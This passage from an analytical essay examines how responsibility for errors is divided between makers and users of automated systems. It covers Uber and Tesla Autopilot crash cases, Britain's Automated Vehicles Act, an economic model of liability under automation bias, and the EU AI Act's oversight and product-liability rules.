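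The investigators gave Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause. They listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its drivers and failure to guard against their complacency as contributing factors. Arizona prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis to charge Uber, but in 2020 a grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and a judge gave her three years' probation. Uber had settled with members of Herzberg's family within weeks of the crash for an undisclosed sum.

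Vasquez only partly fits the description "moral crumple zone", which many people have applied to her. She could have seen Herzberg in time if she had been watching, which was her job. If there was an injustice, it was that prosecutors charged only her, even though Uber controlled the braking, the staffing and the monitoring of drivers. When Uber resumed testing on public roads nine months after the crash, it made three changes that it could have made before it: it put two employees in each car, kept the Volvo's emergency braking switched on and monitored the drivers more closely.

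### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot steers the car and controls its speed, but the driver has to watch the road throughout. McGee dropped his phone and bent down for it. The car ran through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV. She died, and he suffered severe injuries.

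McGee had a great deal of control. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), his foot was on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's 45 mph limit for that road. If he had looked up, he could have seen the intersection clearly from at least 1,000 feet away. He accepted that it was his job to react to stop signs, though he said he had thought the car would stop for a parked vehicle.

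Tesla controlled other things. The owner's manual told drivers to use Autopilot's steering only on highways and limited-access roads, but the software let them switch it on elsewhere, including the county road where McGee crashed. The car detected the stop sign, the SUV and a pedestrian, but it did not warn McGee or brake. In the three months he had owned the car, Autopilot had locked him out 23 times for inattention. He often responded by pulling over, shifting into park and back into drive, and resuming Autopilot. Tesla recorded this behaviour but did not significantly restrict his use of Autopilot.

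In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. The table combines figures from Insurance Journal (2026) and Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*.

| Damages | Amount |
|---|---|
| Total compensation for both victims | About $129 million |
| Tesla's 33% of the compensation | $42.6 million |
| Punitive damages against Tesla | $200 million |
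| Total that Tesla owes | About $243 million |

McGee had already settled with Angulo and with Benavides Leon's estate. Most of what the jury ordered Tesla to pay was punishment for its own conduct, and a much smaller part was compensation for its share of the victims' losses.

The judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which supports Tesla, listed the appeal as pending in August 2026. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the court to throw out the judgment or at least limit the punitive damages to three times Tesla's share of the compensation. That limit would reduce Tesla's total to about $170 million.

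Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that the punitive award has no legal basis, and points out that the jury found the driver, McGee, primarily responsible. McGee's larger share of responsibility is a weak reason to spare Tesla, because punitive damages depend on Tesla's own conduct. The foundation's better argument is that this conduct was not reprehensible enough to punish. The Eleventh Circuit could accept that argument without changing the finding that Tesla was 33% responsible.

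The Chamber and its allies also attack the finding that the car was defective. In U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), they list three features whose absence, according to the victims' lawyers, made the car defective:

- software that stops drivers from using Autopilot on unsuitable roads
- a camera that checks whether the driver is paying attention
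- automatic braking for hazards outside the car's lane

The brief argues that none of these was standard in 2019 and that the last could make cars brake for hazards that aren't there. It also argues that making manufacturers pay for drivers' recklessness will discourage them from developing safety features.

The objection to automatic braking is reasonable, because a car that stops without cause can also injure people. The argument that the features are obvious only in hindsight is weaker for the other two, because the NTSB had already recommended them after investigating an earlier fatal crash. It had asked six carmakers, including Tesla, to limit automated driving to the conditions it was designed for and to find better ways to detect inattentive drivers. Tesla did not respond.

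Autopilot's role in causing the crash is less certain. The victims' experts accepted that McGee could have reached for his phone in an ordinary car, and other drivers have run the same stop sign without Autopilot. One of these experts, Mary Cummings, argued that McGee had come to rely on the car to make up for his lapses, but she had no empirical data that the name "Autopilot" confused drivers. The record of 23 lockouts is stronger evidence against Tesla. Tesla had been warned about this particular driver, and a longer suspension would probably have kept him from using Autopilot that day.

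Regulators seem to have changed Tesla's product more than the verdict has. In December 2023, after a federal investigation, Tesla recalled two million cars for a software update that added alerts and suspended Autopilot use for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. The update did not limit Autopilot to suitable roads, and regulators counted 20 crashes in updated cars when they opened a new investigation. In February 2026 Tesla agreed to drop the name "Autopilot" to avoid a 30-day ban on sales in California, according to Electrek (2026). It has since stopped selling Autopilot as a separate product in the United States and Canada.

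Tempe and Key Largo are weak evidence that the public has shifted blame from drivers to companies, because the two cases followed different legal procedures. Vasquez faced a criminal charge in Tempe, which prosecutors have to prove against each defendant separately, while the civil jury in Key Largo could divide fault by percentages. Uber settled, so no jury decided its share. The victim's position also matters. Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that in the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, the driver had been drinking and the jury cleared Tesla. Benavides Leon, the victim in Key Largo, had never agreed to rely on Autopilot and had no way to supervise it.

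### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 settles who is responsible for the driving before a car goes on the road, whereas a court dividing fault after a crash has to reconstruct what each party could have done. Under the Act, a car qualifies as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without anyone watching the road in case they need to step in. A system like Autopilot would not qualify, because it depends on an attentive driver.

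Under the Act, the government must authorise a company, usually the manufacturer or software developer, to take responsibility for how each self-driving car drives. The Act calls the person in the driving seat the "user-in-charge". While the car drives itself, that person can't be prosecuted for offences such as speeding or running a red light. If the person needs to take over, the car must issue a "transition demand" and allow time to respond.

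| Situation | Who is responsible for the driving |
|---|---|
| The car only assists the driver | The driver |
| The car is driving itself | The authorised company |
| The car has asked the person to take over, and the time allowed has not run out | The authorised company |
| The time allowed has run out | The person in the driving seat |

The person keeps other duties throughout, such as insuring the car and staying fit to take over. On journeys with nobody in charge, such as a robotaxi ride, a licensed operator takes on duties that a driver would otherwise have.

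The Act requires the government's safety principles to aim for self-driving vehicles to drive at least as safely as careful and competent humans. Regulators can fine a company or withdraw its authorisation, and a company that gives them false safety information commits a crime. Misleading marketing about self-driving is also an offence. Separate inspectors will investigate incidents without assigning blame, as in aviation. Under an earlier law, the insurer compensates people injured by a self-driving car and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault. Victims therefore don't have to prove that the software was defective to be compensated.

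In 2025 the government said that it planned to have the full system in place in the second half of 2027, so there is little evidence of how it works. The handover is the likely weak point. A person who has been reading for an hour has to understand the road again within the time the car allows, and they lose their legal protection when that time runs out. If the time is too short, they will become responsible for the hardest part of the drive before they are ready to take over.

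### Which lessons apply to AI tools

An airliner has a defined task and its crashes are obvious, and aviation built its reporting and approval systems around these two facts. AI tools that analyse documents or answer questions often have no defined task, no obvious sign of failure and no comparable systems for reporting and approval.

| | Airliner | Self-driving car in Britain | Asylum summary tool | General-purpose assistant |
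|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Fly within set limits | Drive in approved conditions | Summarise interviews | Whatever the user asks |
| Serious failure | A crash | A crash | A missing fact in a tidy summary | Depends on the task |
| Who finds out | Investigators and the public | Police, insurers and inspectors | Possibly nobody | Possibly nobody |
| Who approves it | A regulator | A regulator | The ministry that uses it | Usually the company that makes it |

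Even among vehicles, outside approval is not universal. American carmakers certify their own cars, and regulators step in afterwards, as they did with Tesla.

Unlike a plane crash, an arrest left out of a summary leaves no obvious evidence, so a ministry that waits for reports of errors will conclude that it has few. It has to look for errors, for example by having someone reread the transcripts from a random sample of decided claims. If 2% of summaries contain a serious omission, a sample of 50 has a 64% chance of including at least one, and a sample of 150 has a 95% chance. These audits are slow, but they give investigators cases to start from.

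Boeing tested pilots on an isolated symptom and concluded that they could handle the fault. Designers of AI tools make the same mistake when they ask testers to find the error in a summary, because the request tells testers that there is an error, and a caseworker with a full queue would not know that.

Product makers can also learn from McGee's 23 lockouts. A summary tool can record how often caseworkers open the transcript. If most never do, the maker could warn the ministry, make the transcript harder to skip or stop offering the tool for refusals. But managers could use the same records to discipline caseworkers who are only trying to meet their targets, and caseworkers who fear this will open transcripts without reading them. The records are more useful if they go to someone who, like an air accident investigator, is trying to find the cause rather than assign blame.

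Such an investigator needs evidence that the company holds. In the Tesla case, Electrek reported, the judge penalised the company for wilful violations after an independent researcher recovered crash data that Tesla had told the victims' lawyers did not exist. An AI investigation would need the prompt, the model version and the original output. The Home Office has refused to release its prompts to campaigners, so an investigator without legal powers might be refused them too.

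The British Act's arrangement is harder to transfer to AI tools. It frees the person in the driver's seat from watching the road because the company has accepted responsibility for a task that regulators can define and test. Most AI companies tell users to check everything, which leaves users in the position of an Autopilot driver. A company could take on more responsibility for a narrow function. For example, the maker of a legal research tool could guarantee that every case the tool cites exists, so that lawyers could spend their time checking whether the cases support the argument. But no company could sensibly give such a guarantee for everything people ask a chatbot.

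In some ways, users of AI analysis tools are better placed than pilots. The Ethiopian crew had minutes to save the aircraft, while a ministry can delay a refusal letter until a second person has read the transcript. The ministry therefore has less excuse than an airline for relying on one person's attention.

Approval by a regulator would help with tools that have a defined task, since the regulator could demand the evidence that Green wants agencies to publish. The regulator could test a general-purpose model for common failures such as invented facts, but could not test every use. Approval also guarantees little if the regulator accepts the company's assumptions about users, as the FAA did when it certified the 737 MAX.

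## Dividing liability by who can prevent the error

Companies also take care because they may have to pay for the harm their products do. Lawmakers decide who pays when a user acts on an AI tool's mistake, and economists have studied which choice prevents the most harm for the least money and effort. The economists predict how people will act under each rule rather than assign blame for what people have already done.

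### The least-cost avoider

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that accident law should minimise the sum of the harm from accidents and the cost of avoiding them. By this standard, an accident is not worth preventing if prevention costs more than the harm. Calabresi proposed that whoever could avoid the harm most cheaply, whom economists now often call the least-cost avoider, should pay for it. That party then has a reason to prevent an accident whenever prevention costs less than the harm.

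Suppose 5,000 lawyers use the same legal research tool and each spends half an hour a week checking that its citations exist. Together they spend 130,000 hours a year. If the tool's maker could build an automatic check in 2,000 hours, the maker would be the least-cost avoider. With a general chatbot, the lawyer is often the least-cost avoider, for the reasons given earlier.

The least-cost avoider need not have done anything wrong, because Calabresi's proposal concerns compensation and not blame.

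### When both parties should take care

The cheapest solution is often for both the maker and the user to act. In an invented example, 10% of a tool's outputs are wrong, and each error the user misses costs an outsider £1,000. The maker can reduce the error rate to 4% by spending £20 per output. The user can catch half of the errors by spending £12 worth of time on each output.

| Who takes care | Expected harm | Cost of care | Total |
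|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | £100 | £0 | £100 |
| Maker only | £40 | £20 | £60 |
| User only | £50 | £12 | £62 |
| Both | £20 | £32 | £52 |

If the maker has to pay for all the harm, the user has no financial reason to check, and the total is £60. Splitting the cost of the harm equally doesn't help, because only one of them would act. Once the maker has improved the tool, checking would cost the user £12 and save her only £10. If she is already checking, improving the tool would cost the maker £20 and save it only £15.

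A negligence rule can solve this problem. If the user is liable only when she fails to take reasonable care, she will check the tool's output to avoid liability. The maker then expects to pay for the remaining errors, so it improves the tool. But the court has to determine whether the user took reasonable care. A log can show that a caseworker had a transcript open for ten minutes, but not how hard she thought about it.

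Another solution works through the price of the tool. Suppose the law makes the user pay for all the harm. If she checks, she expects to pay £50 per output with the ordinary tool and £20 with the improved one, so she would pay up to £30 more for the improved tool. The improvement costs the maker only £20, so the maker has a reason to provide it. Both parties take care even though only the user is liable, provided she knows how often each version is wrong.

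### A model of a maker and a user

Obidzinski and Oytana (2025), in *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules*, examine what happens when the user doesn't know this. The two economists, who work at French universities, built a mathematical model of a tool that gives advice and leaves the decision to a person. Events happen in this order:

1. Lawmakers set α, the share of any loss that the user bears. The maker bears the rest.
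2. The maker chooses the tool's accuracy, q, which is the probability that its prediction is right. It also sets the price.
3. The user decides whether to buy the tool, and sees its prediction.
4. The user chooses how much effort, e, to put into judging the case.
5. She acts on what she knows, and a wrong decision can harm someone else.

For example, a tool might predict whether a patient has cancer. The doctor puts effort into working out whether intensive treatment would help the patient if he did have cancer, and she finds out with probability e. If she learns that treatment would not help, she doesn't treat him, so a false prediction of cancer does no harm.

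The doctor's effort therefore protects the patient without testing the prediction. A caseworker who rereads a transcript, by contrast, is checking whether the tool got the facts right. The model fits a doctor weighing a treatment better than it fits someone checking a summary.

When the tool predicts cancer, the expected harm is:

(1 − q) × (1 − (1 − v)e) × c

v is the probability that treatment would benefit a patient who has cancer, and c is the harm from treating a patient who does not. The first part of the formula is the chance that the prediction is wrong, and the second is the chance that the doctor does not find a reason to withhold treatment.

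### Why full user liability can be best

Obidzinski and Oytana find that if users know how accurate the tool is, the best rule is to make users liable for the whole loss. The user then puts in the right amount of effort, because she bears all the harm her effort could prevent. The maker also chooses the right level of accuracy, because it can charge her the full value of any improvement.

This supports the case for holding users liable for errors, but the maker of an unreliable tool still loses money, because it has to sell the tool cheaply to customers who know what its mistakes will cost them. Making the maker liable as well would weaken users' reason to take care. It could also discourage the maker from improving accuracy, because users relax when a tool improves and the maker would pay for some of the resulting harm.

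The result depends heavily on how well users know a tool's error rate. A hospital that has tested a tool on its own scans may know this rate well, but someone who has used a chatbot for a month without noticing a mistake probably doesn't know how often it errs.

### How overconfidence reduces effort

Users may instead believe that the tool is more accurate than it is, as many experiments on reliance would suggest. A user keeps adding effort until a little more would cost her as much as she expects it to save. If she believes the accuracy is q̃, this happens when:

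α(1 − q̃)(1 − v)c = marginal cost of effort

Suppose that v is 0.5, c is 100 and the marginal cost of effort is 50e. With these invented numbers, her effort equals α(1 − q̃), her share of the loss multiplied by the error rate she believes the tool has. The tool's true accuracy is 80% in every row of the table.

| Accuracy the user believes | Loss she bears | Effort | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
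| 80% | All of it | 0.2 | 18 |
| 95% | All of it | 0.05 | 19.5 |
| 95% | Half | 0.025 | 19.75 |
| 95% | Four times the loss | 0.2 | 18 |

The total cost of effort here is 25e², which simplifies the model. Obidzinski and Oytana assume that the marginal cost rises without limit as effort approaches 1, so no user can be certain of finding out everything.

Overconfidence cuts the user's effort by three-quarters, and halving her liability halves the effort that remains. If only her effort mattered, sharing the loss with the maker would be a mistake. Restoring her effort to its original level of 0.2 would require damages of four times the loss, but the model caps her share at the whole loss.

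Quadruple damages would also burden users who judge the tool correctly. A user who knew that its accuracy was 80% would raise her effort to 0.8, spending an extra 15 to prevent harm worth 6. Convincing the overconfident user of the tool's true error rate would restore her effort to 0.2 without changing anyone's liability.

The last column of the table shows that her effort makes only a small difference in this example. Even if she made none, the expected harm would be 20. Raising the tool's accuracy from 80% to 85% would prevent far more harm than restoring her effort, so liability's effect on the maker matters more than its effect on her.

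### How shared liability affects accuracy

When users bear all the liability, the maker earns what users think an improvement is worth. Users who think the tool already makes few mistakes will pay little for one that makes fewer.

To extend the example, suppose the user always expects a quarter of the errors that the tool makes, so she expects 5% when the true rate is 20%. If the maker halves the true rate to 10%, her estimate falls by only 2.5 percentage points, while the true rate falls by 10. She therefore values the improvement at about a quarter of its true worth, and the maker has too little reason to pay for it.

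Now suppose the maker bears half the loss. Each improvement directly saves it half of the improvement's true value, and it can still charge the user for about an eighth of that value, so its reward rises from about a quarter of the true value to about five-eighths. The user's effort falls from 0.05 to 0.025, but raising accuracy from 80% to about 80.3% would make up for the extra harm. Sharing the loss is a good idea here unless improvements are extremely expensive.

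Obidzinski and Oytana conclude more cautiously that, in general, giving the maker some liability might raise or lower accuracy when users' beliefs about accuracy rise more slowly than accuracy itself. This is because the maker also has to consider how much less care users will take. In the example, the effect of this drop in care is tiny because the user makes so little effort anyway, but it could be large with a more careful user and different costs.

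Users' beliefs about a tool's accuracy can also rise faster than the accuracy itself, for instance when the maker oversells a small improvement. Users then overpay for improvements, and the maker spends more on accuracy than the prevented harm is worth. Making the maker liable for some of the loss can correct this by leading it to make the tool less accurate. Users put in more effort when the tool is less accurate but less effort when they bear a smaller share of the loss, and either effect may be larger.

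A patient might reasonably object to a rule that helps by making the tool less accurate. Obidzinski and Oytana count a pound saved by the maker as equal to a pound of harm to the patient, which is standard in economics but ignores who bears the harm. Their case for shared liability is also more persuasive when the maker spends too little on accuracy. That is likely to be common when users greatly overestimate a tool's accuracy, because nobody can believe a tool is more than 100% accurate. If users think an 80% accurate tool is 95% accurate, their estimate can rise by only five points, while its true accuracy can rise by 20.

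Users' overestimation of a tool's accuracy matters more to the choice of liability rule when it is large relative to the tool's real error rate. A user who thinks that a 98% accurate tool is 99.5% accurate is wrong by only 1.5 points, but she fails to expect three-quarters of its errors. A user who thinks that an 80% accurate tool is 95% accurate fails to expect the same proportion. Users of a very reliable tool can therefore be nearly right about its accuracy and still take much too little care.

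No single split of liability is best for every tool, and when users are biased, even the best split generally falls short of the ideal. To choose the best split, lawmakers would have to know how biased users are and how their beliefs change as the tool improves. Lawmakers could instead set a minimum standard of accuracy and hold the maker liable only if its tool falls below it, but they would then need other information that is also hard to get. Makers usually know more than regulators about which improvements are feasible, and a court may struggle to establish how much a company invested in accuracy.

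In other theoretical work that supports this conclusion, Obidzinski and Oytana report that shared liability can also help when users are inattentive or give too little weight to the future. But these results are about imagined makers and users. They identify what a good rule depends on, and don't measure how companies respond to liability.

### What the model leaves out

The user in the model buys the tool, works with it and pays for the harm. In most workplaces, different people have these roles. The Home Office chooses the summary tool and would owe the damages for a wrongful refusal, but a caseworker uses the tool. Her share of the loss is close to zero whatever the legal value of α.

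It makes more sense to treat the deploying organisation as the model's user. Effort then includes the checking time the organisation pays for, and the bias is its managers' mistaken belief about the tool. On this reading, full user liability means that the employer pays, and the result doesn't justify passing the cost to its staff. The employer still has to get careful work from people whose effort it can't fully observe, and a two-party model leaves out that problem.

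Liability also works only if someone discovers the harm and claims for it. If one harmed person in ten claims, a well-informed user who is fully liable expects to pay a tenth of the loss, and her effort in the example falls from 0.2 to 0.02. Applicants who never learn that a summary left out an arrest can't claim for it, however well lawmakers divide the liability.

The model also leaves out makers' influence on how much users trust a tool. It fixes the relation between true and believed accuracy, so the maker can exploit the bias but can't create it. According to Microsoft's guidance page *Overreliance on AI*, however, overreliance typically results from designs that make errors difficult to spot.

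If the maker could make users overestimate the tool's accuracy, full user liability would reward it for doing so. In the example, a fully liable user who believes the tool is 80% accurate expects each prediction of cancer to cost her 19 in liability and effort. If a confident tone persuades her that it is 95% accurate, she expects a cost of about 5, so the maker can charge her about 14 more without improving the tool. If the maker bore the whole loss, she would have no reason to pay extra for real or imagined accuracy, and the maker would gain nothing by persuading her. This is a better argument for maker liability than any in the model, though a rule against misleading design might achieve the same with less effect on users' effort.

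People can also miss errors without overestimating a tool's accuracy. The students in Skitka's experiment underestimated the accuracy of their automated aid and still relied on it too much. Changing their liability might have made them more careful, but correcting that belief would not have.

Obidzinski and Oytana also assume that both parties can pay. A freelance adviser with savings of 30 who causes harm of 100 can lose only 30, so her effort falls from 0.2 to 0.06 even if she judges the tool correctly. Hay and Spier (2005) studied products whose users harm other people and found that users should bear the full loss if they can afford it. If they can't, it may be best for the manufacturer to pay the rest. A manufacturer may also be unable to pay if it is a start-up with few assets. Compulsory insurance could help in both cases.

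Finally, the maker in the model is a monopolist that can charge the user everything she is willing to pay. Miceli and Segerson (2021) found that when consumers misjudge a product's risks and makers compete perfectly, it is best to make the makers fully liable. That is the opposite of the rule for a well-informed user facing a monopolist. Real markets lie between monopoly and perfect competition, because several companies sell rival AI models, but a hospital that has built its records around one supplier's software can't easily switch.

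Competition may also reduce the bias. A monopolist has no reason to tell customers that they overrate its tool, but a rival may gain by pointing out its errors. Users who mistrust algorithms may instead underestimate a good tool, and so put in too much effort when using it or not buy it at all. Obidzinski and Oytana expect that shared liability could sometimes help in that case too.

### Whom experts hold responsible

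In the survey of 272 AI risk experts described earlier, Saeri and colleagues asked a question similar to Calabresi's. They defined responsibility as a combination of capability, obligation and causal influence. They used the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous ratings, read one another's reasons and can then revise their ratings.

The experts rated each party from 1 (not at all responsible) to 5 (primarily responsible). They held developers and regulators of general-purpose AI most responsible, with median ratings of 4 or 5 on most risks. Deploying organisations came next, with moderate to high responsibility for many risks. The experts gave users at most moderate responsibility, and people affected by AI decisions usually scored 2 or 3.

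These ratings are only a rough guide to AI-induced cognitive errors, because the closest of the 24 risks, "overreliance and unsafe use", covers emotional dependence on chatbots as well as misplaced trust in their answers. Of the experts, 111 claimed expertise in this risk. A developer might bear most of the responsibility for a chatbot that encourages lonely people to depend on it, and much less for a hospital's decision to give its radiologists thirty seconds per scan.

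In written comments on overreliance, one of the experts accepted that developers are primarily responsible "in some sense", but argued that the firms buying their models can and will ignore safeguards that work. These firms "have reasons and incentives not to" use such safeguards, the expert wrote, and are responsible if they don't. On the related risk that people lose their autonomy to AI, one expert considered users primarily responsible, while another chose the developers of general-purpose models.

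Saeri and colleagues found that experts agreed more about who was primarily responsible than about who was moderately responsible, a category that often includes deployers. They regard most of the disagreement as a matter of values that more data would not settle. Some of it may also come from the question, because the experts gave a single rating for all three parts of the definition. Two experts could agree that a developer has more skill and a hospital has more influence over what its doctors do, yet rate the hospital differently because they weigh skill and influence differently.

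The ratings are opinions from a particular group of experts, most of whom worked at universities or other research organisations. About 4% worked at leading AI companies, and many had chosen to specialise in AI's risks. According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the study and reviewed its design but did not influence the results.

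The ratings also cannot show who the least-cost avoider is, because the survey had no question about what prevention would cost. An expert might give a model developer a rating of 5 because it has the most skilled engineers, even if a hospital could prevent the same error more cheaply by giving its doctors two more minutes per scan.

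## How current law divides responsibility

Under the EU's AI Act, a hospital that uses an AI tool and the company that supplies it will have separate legal duties to prevent errors, regardless of which could do so more cheaply. These duties apply before anyone is harmed. The law on compensation, which applies afterwards, varies more between countries and is less settled.

### Provider and deployer under the AI Act

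The Act calls the supplier the provider and the hospital the deployer. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the definitions. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority for anything except personal, non-professional activity.

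Under the EU AI Act, an organisation can be both a provider and a deployer. A ministry would be both if it commissioned a summary tool and ran it under its own name. A caseworker at the ministry would be neither, because she uses the tool under the ministry's authority. A self-employed lawyer who uses a chatbot for work is a deployer.

The strictest of these duties cover only "high-risk" systems. Laux and Ruschemeier explain in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) that a system can be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product and affects safety, or because organisations use it in a listed area such as education, asylum or criminal proceedings. The European Commission has estimated that 5% to 15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk. A general assistant that office staff use to draft reports is usually not high-risk.

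Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the official text, the system must enable the people overseeing it to:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and monitor it for malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- override or disregard its output, or decide not to use it
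- stop it safely

The provider can build safeguards into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. Article 14 prescribes a specific check only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. This rule does not apply in policing, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate.

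The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither requirement mentions time, but a court could reasonably decide that a caseworker with five minutes per claim lacks the necessary support.

Article 4, on AI literacy, covers far more organisations. *AI literacy*, guidance from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, explains that the article applies to providers and deployers of any size, includes ordinary chatbots, and extends to contractors. The article used to require measures to ensure, as far as possible, that staff had sufficient AI literacy. Since July 2026 it has required only measures to support the development of AI literacy, and organisations don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. A European firm that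 trained its staff as Deloitte did would probably have complied with either version, although that training did not keep invented references out of a client's report.

The amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, also postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The table lists the new dates, as reported in Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

| Systems | Date the high-risk rules apply |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems in the listed areas | 2 December 2027 (previously 2 August 2026) |
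| Systems embedded in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems intended for public authorities | Compliance required by 2 August 2030 |

A stand-alone system already on the market on 2 December 2027 has to meet the rules only if someone substantially modifies it later. A company that starts selling a recruitment tool in November 2027 and leaves it largely unchanged may therefore never have to comply with Article 14. Public authorities must eventually comply even if their systems are unchanged, but an asylum ministry could have until 2030 to do so.

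### Whether awareness of a bias removes it

Laux and Ruschemeier believe Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias, automation bias. They doubt the article will do much about this bias, because it requires providers to make people aware of the bias but does not directly require anyone to reduce it. A provider might think that a paragraph in the manual meets the requirement.

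The experiments described earlier support this doubt. Pilots acted on a false alert that they knew they should check, and medical students deferred to ChatGPT about as often with a warning as without one.

The EU AI Act places the duty to address automation bias mainly on the provider, although the deployer controls causes such as workload and training. Article 14 names only providers, and Article 26 does not mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that deployers plausibly share the duty because courts should read the two articles together, but the Act does not settle this.

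Suppose a radiologist who has thirty seconds per scan accepts a wrong result from an AI tool. The provider can say it explained automation bias in the manual, and the hospital can say it assigned a trained specialist. More time per scan would probably have helped most, but it would not have made the radiologist more aware of the bias, so that remedy fits poorly with the wording of Article 14.

Enforcement would be difficult too. A provider that breaches its duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But a regulator would first have to show that the provider had failed to enable awareness, which is a state of mind. The radiologist's mistake doesn't prove automation bias, because she might have made the same mistake without the tool. Laux and Ruschemeier note that psychologists need many decisions, and usually an experiment, to establish a bias.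 They expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could, for instance, check timestamps to see how quickly someone approved each output.

It can also be unclear whether the overseer made a mistake. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of a recruitment tool whose provider promises that each group's selection rate will be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. The tool selects three of ten women and four of ten men, so the women's rate is 75% of the men's. The overseer should object under the provider's standard. But selecting one more woman would have raised the figure to 100%, and EU discrimination law depends more on context than on a fixed percentage. An overseer who accepts the result may be deferring to the machine or exercising sound judgement.

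Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system effectively, and awareness of automation bias is only one of the five abilities it lists. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a provider can't meet this standard without assessing whether its measures work. If courts agree, a warning about automation bias in the manual will not be enough to comply.

Prescribing particular safeguards would also have been risky. Making users give their own answer before seeing the tool's has reduced overreliance in some experiments but not in others. If the Act had required every tool to explain its answers, it would have imposed a feature that has made members of the public follow wrong advice about moles more often. A general duty allows safeguards to change as research improves.

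The two articles also fit together better than the criticism suggests. A provider can specify measures for the deployer to carry out, and Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the provider's instructions. If the instructions state that a radiologist needs at least two minutes per scan, a hospital that allows only thirty seconds breaches Article 26.

This defence depends on providers writing such instructions, and a company selling its software as a time-saver has little reason to demand two minutes per scan. It has more reason to write "verify every output", which the hospital's staff may not have time to do. The legal rule is therefore a sound framework, but it will achieve little unless someone other than the provider fills in the details.

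Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the technical standards that will accompany the Act could require both providers and deployers to keep up with research on how people work with AI. They describe testing each oversight arrangement for automation bias as a possible "gold standard", but doubt that lawmakers will want to impose the cost on every high-risk system. The cost is easier to justify for a tool that thousands of caseworkers will use, since one test could inform all their decisions.

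### Tools that only assist

A provider can avoid the high-risk rules, even in a listed area, if it concludes that its system poses no significant risk. One possible ground under Article 6 is that the system performs only a preparatory task for an assessment that a person will make. The provider of an asylum summary tool in the EU could try to rely on this, because the tool summarises the interview and a caseworker decides the claim.

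Laux and Ruschemeier call this a protection gap. People can rely too heavily on a system that its provider designed only to support them, yet the exemption takes no account of this automation bias. The provider also decides for itself, before selling the system, whether the exemption applies. Laux and Ruschemeier would let a provider claim the exemption only after checking its safeguards against the bias. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* quotes the researcher Johannes Walter as saying that too many people see human oversight as "a panacea" and stop worrying about the AI once somebody is checking it.

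EU data-protection law gives less weight to a person's signature on a decision. It restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, and in 2023 the EU's Court of Justice applied this restriction to SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores. A score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender's choice depends decisively on it, even though the lender's employee can decide otherwise. Laux and Ruschemeier infer that an organisation could comply with the AI Act's oversight rules and still be making automated decisions under data-protection law. It is less clear whether this reasoning covers a summary, which can shape a decision without recommending one.

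### Product liability in Europe

The AI Act's fines go to the state, so a person harmed by an AI tool has to seek compensation under other laws. One is the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, which treats software, including AI, as a product. A victim has to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to update their national rules, and the new rules cover products that companies put on the market after that date.

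Proving a defect in a complex AI system can be very hard for an outsider. Htin points out in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* that the directive eases this burden with a presumption in the victim's favour, which the company can rebut with evidence such as its logs. To benefit from the presumption, a victim who faces excessive technical difficulty must still show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely.

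Several of the directive's provisions support the case for built-in safeguards. According to its preamble, a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe, which resembles the order of controls in medical devices. A third party's carelessness does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the victim. If a defective diagnostic tool misleads a doctor who should have checked it, the patient can claim the full loss from the tool's maker. The developer of the underlying model can also be liable if a defect in the model made the whole product defective.

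But the directive covers only death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property not used solely for work, and loss of non-professional data, so it leaves out many of the harms that follow from a wrong judgement.

| Result of an AI tool's mistake | Can the victim claim under the directive? |
|---|---|
| A patient is injured by the wrong treatment | Yes, if the tool was defective |
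| An applicant loses an asylum claim | Not for the refusal itself |
| A traveller pays too much for a ticket | No, because the loss is purely financial |
| A false accusation costs a business customers | No, because the loss is purely financial |

Companies may also argue that a wrong answer is bad information, not a defective product. In 2021 the Court of Justice considered the case of a reader who suffered a toxic reaction after following an Austrian newspaper column, which said to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. The court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The revised directive's preamble still excludes information from the definition of a product.

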